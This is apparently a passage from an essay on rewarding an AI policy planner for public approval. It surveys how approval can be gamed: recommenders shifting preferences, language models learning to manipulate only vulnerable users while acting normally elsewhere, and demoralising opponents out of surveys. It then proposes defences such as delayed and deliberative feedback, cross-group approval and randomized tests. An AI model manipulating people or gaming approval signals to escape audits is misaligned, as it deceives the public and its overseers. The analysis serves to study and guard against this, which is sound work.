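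Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users' tastes easier to satisfy. They use past data to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, then compare the prediction with changes they consider safe, such as how tastes would have developed without its interference. In their simulations, penalising departures from these safe changes prevented manipulation and still kept users engaged.

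It is hard for a government to decide which changes in people's preferences are safe. Policy has always changed what people want, sometimes for the better. For example, many people opposed bans on smoking in bars but came to like them. A planner barred from changing preferences could not introduce a reform like that, but without any limit it could justify almost anything by its later popularity.

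A system may also manipulate only the people who are easiest to influence. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, a few of whom would reward harmful or manipulative replies. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who checked conversations with 100 random users would have a 13 percent chance of finding no vulnerable users.

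### Changing who answers

An approval rating can rise even when nobody's opinion has changed. After the first presidential debate of 2012, polls suggested that many voters had switched from Barack Obama to Mitt Romney. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Andrew Gelman, Sharad Goel and colleagues, 2016) examined this apparent swing using about 750,000 interviews conducted through the Xbox games console. Many respondents took part repeatedly, and their answers showed that few had changed their minds. Most of the swing came from Democrats becoming less willing to answer after Obama's poor performance.

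Low response rates make polls very sensitive to this. Suppose half the public approves of a planner, half disapproves, and 3 percent of each group answers the survey. If disapproving people become slightly more discouraged and only 2.7 percent of them answer, measured approval rises to

3 / (3 + 2.7) = 52.6 percent

A planner would otherwise have to win over 2.6 percent of the whole public to get the same increase. Interviewing more people would not correct the imbalance.

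Many pollsters now weight their samples by party or past vote, which corrects for a shortage of Democrats but not for a shortage of disappointed Republicans, because the Republicans who still answer are counted as representing those who don't. A planner could learn to exploit this without anyone intending it. If its reward tended to rise after announcements that left opponents too demoralised to answer surveys, training would favour such announcements.

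### Asking people later

One way to make approval more reliable is to wait before asking for it. OpenAI first responded to the flattery problem with a plan, described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that immediate ratings miss how AI changes people over months of use. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive when they started using AI but gradually lost expertise.

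Delaying the reward works best against effects that wear off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the persuasion remained after a month, so a reward based on opinions a month later would remove more than half of the benefit of persuading people. The delay would also give people time to discover false claims. However, it slows learning and makes feedback scarce, and Anderson and colleagues note that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. Later opinions can also reflect other events. Residents judging a city's bus timetable after a year may also be reacting to that year's roadworks and fare changes.

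Waiting longer to measure approval doesn't prevent lasting changes in what people want, and may make them worse. A planner judged on next year's approval has more reason to spend the year lowering people's expectations than one judged on tomorrow's. Long delays therefore need a check on preference change, such as the one Carroll and colleagues propose.

### Asking people who have deliberated

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced information, hears from experts on different sides and discusses the issue before answering. The results can differ greatly from those of ordinary polls. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend deliberating at America in One Room. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent.

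A fresh, randomly chosen panel would be harder for a planner to influence than the whole public, as long as the planner didn't supply the briefing material. But a panel of 500 has a margin of error of more than 4 points even if everyone invited takes part, and organisers can run only a few panels a year. Panels would therefore be more useful for checking a planner than for training it.

AI could make deliberation cheaper. *Agora* (2026) notes that participants in an experiment by Tessler and colleagues often preferred an AI mediator's summaries of their common ground to those written by human mediators. The AI mediator chose its statements partly by predicting which ones participants would endorse, so it was again optimising partly for approval. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as statements people accept for the purposes of a conversation,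 without necessarily believing them deeply. A planner could therefore get people to agree on vague statements that nobody cares much about. The same paper suggests that a mediator could instead state exactly where people disagree, which would give voters and officials more useful information.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that developers should judge AI systems for public deliberation by whether discussion is informed and representative, not by engagement. That is a better standard, but both qualities are harder to measure than engagement, and a system trained on a score for either could learn to game it.

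### Requiring approval from opposed groups

Designers can also reward only approval that crosses political divides. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, works this way. Its algorithm explains each rating of a note as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all of these from the pattern of ratings, and X generally shows a note only if its estimated quality is at least 0.4. Suppose the average rating across all notes is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and nine in ten are on the left while the rest are on the right. Left-wing raters give one note a 1 and right-wing raters give it a 0. Everyone gives a second note 0.9. Both notes have a mean rating of 0.9, but the algorithm attributes most of the first note's popularity to its viewpoint and estimates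 its quality at only 0.1. It estimates the second note's quality at 0.5, so X shows only the second note.

A government could use a simpler version, in which the reward is the approval rating in whichever party approves less. Pew found 5 percent approval of President Trump on the Democratic side in April 2026, so his reward would be 5, and only gains among Democrats would raise it. A planner would get no reward for exciting its own supporters with populist attacks on the other side, so this is a good defence against much of what El and Zou observed.

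Requiring approval from every group is a poor defence against anything that appeals to everybody. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51 to 90 percent in the weeks around the 11 September 2001 attacks, with large gains in both parties, though people's lives had not improved. A planner might learn that an outside enemy is the quickest way to win over its opponents. The rule also gives each group a veto. Most white Southerners opposed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so a planner that needed their approval would not have proposed it.

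### A test that separates service from persuasion

Researchers could find out how a planner wins approval by varying its policies and its messages separately. In the bus example, they would randomly assign neighbourhoods to get more buses, the planner's messages, both or neither, and then compare satisfaction:

| | No messages | Planner's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | 40% | 45% |
| More buses | 46% | 51% |

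In these made-up results, the buses add 6 points and the messages add 5. The researchers would then train the planner for longer and repeat the experiment. Suppose satisfaction in neighbourhoods that get both rises from 51 to 60 percent. If satisfaction also rises from 46 to 55 percent in neighbourhoods that get only the buses, the planner has learned to serve people better. If it stays at 46 percent in those neighbourhoods but reaches 54 percent in neighbourhoods that get only the messages, the planner has learned to persuade.

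To test whether the planner's messages mislead people, researchers should send some neighbourhoods a short, accurate bulletin from an independent body instead. If the bulletin raises satisfaction just as much, the planner was probably informing people. To test whether the planner has changed what people expect, researchers could ask residents of untreated neighbourhoods to try the new service and rate it, since the planner has had no chance to influence what they want. Researchers would also have to interview the same people before and after, and pay reluctant ones to respond, so that a change in who answers is not mistaken for a change in opinion.

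Detecting a 6-point difference would take about 1,100 people in each group if researchers could assign individuals at random, and more if they had to assign whole neighbourhoods. A large city could run a test that size on its buses. A national government could test messages and many benefits and services this way. For economy-wide policies such as interest rates, it could measure how much approval the planner's messages add, but not how much the policy itself deserves.
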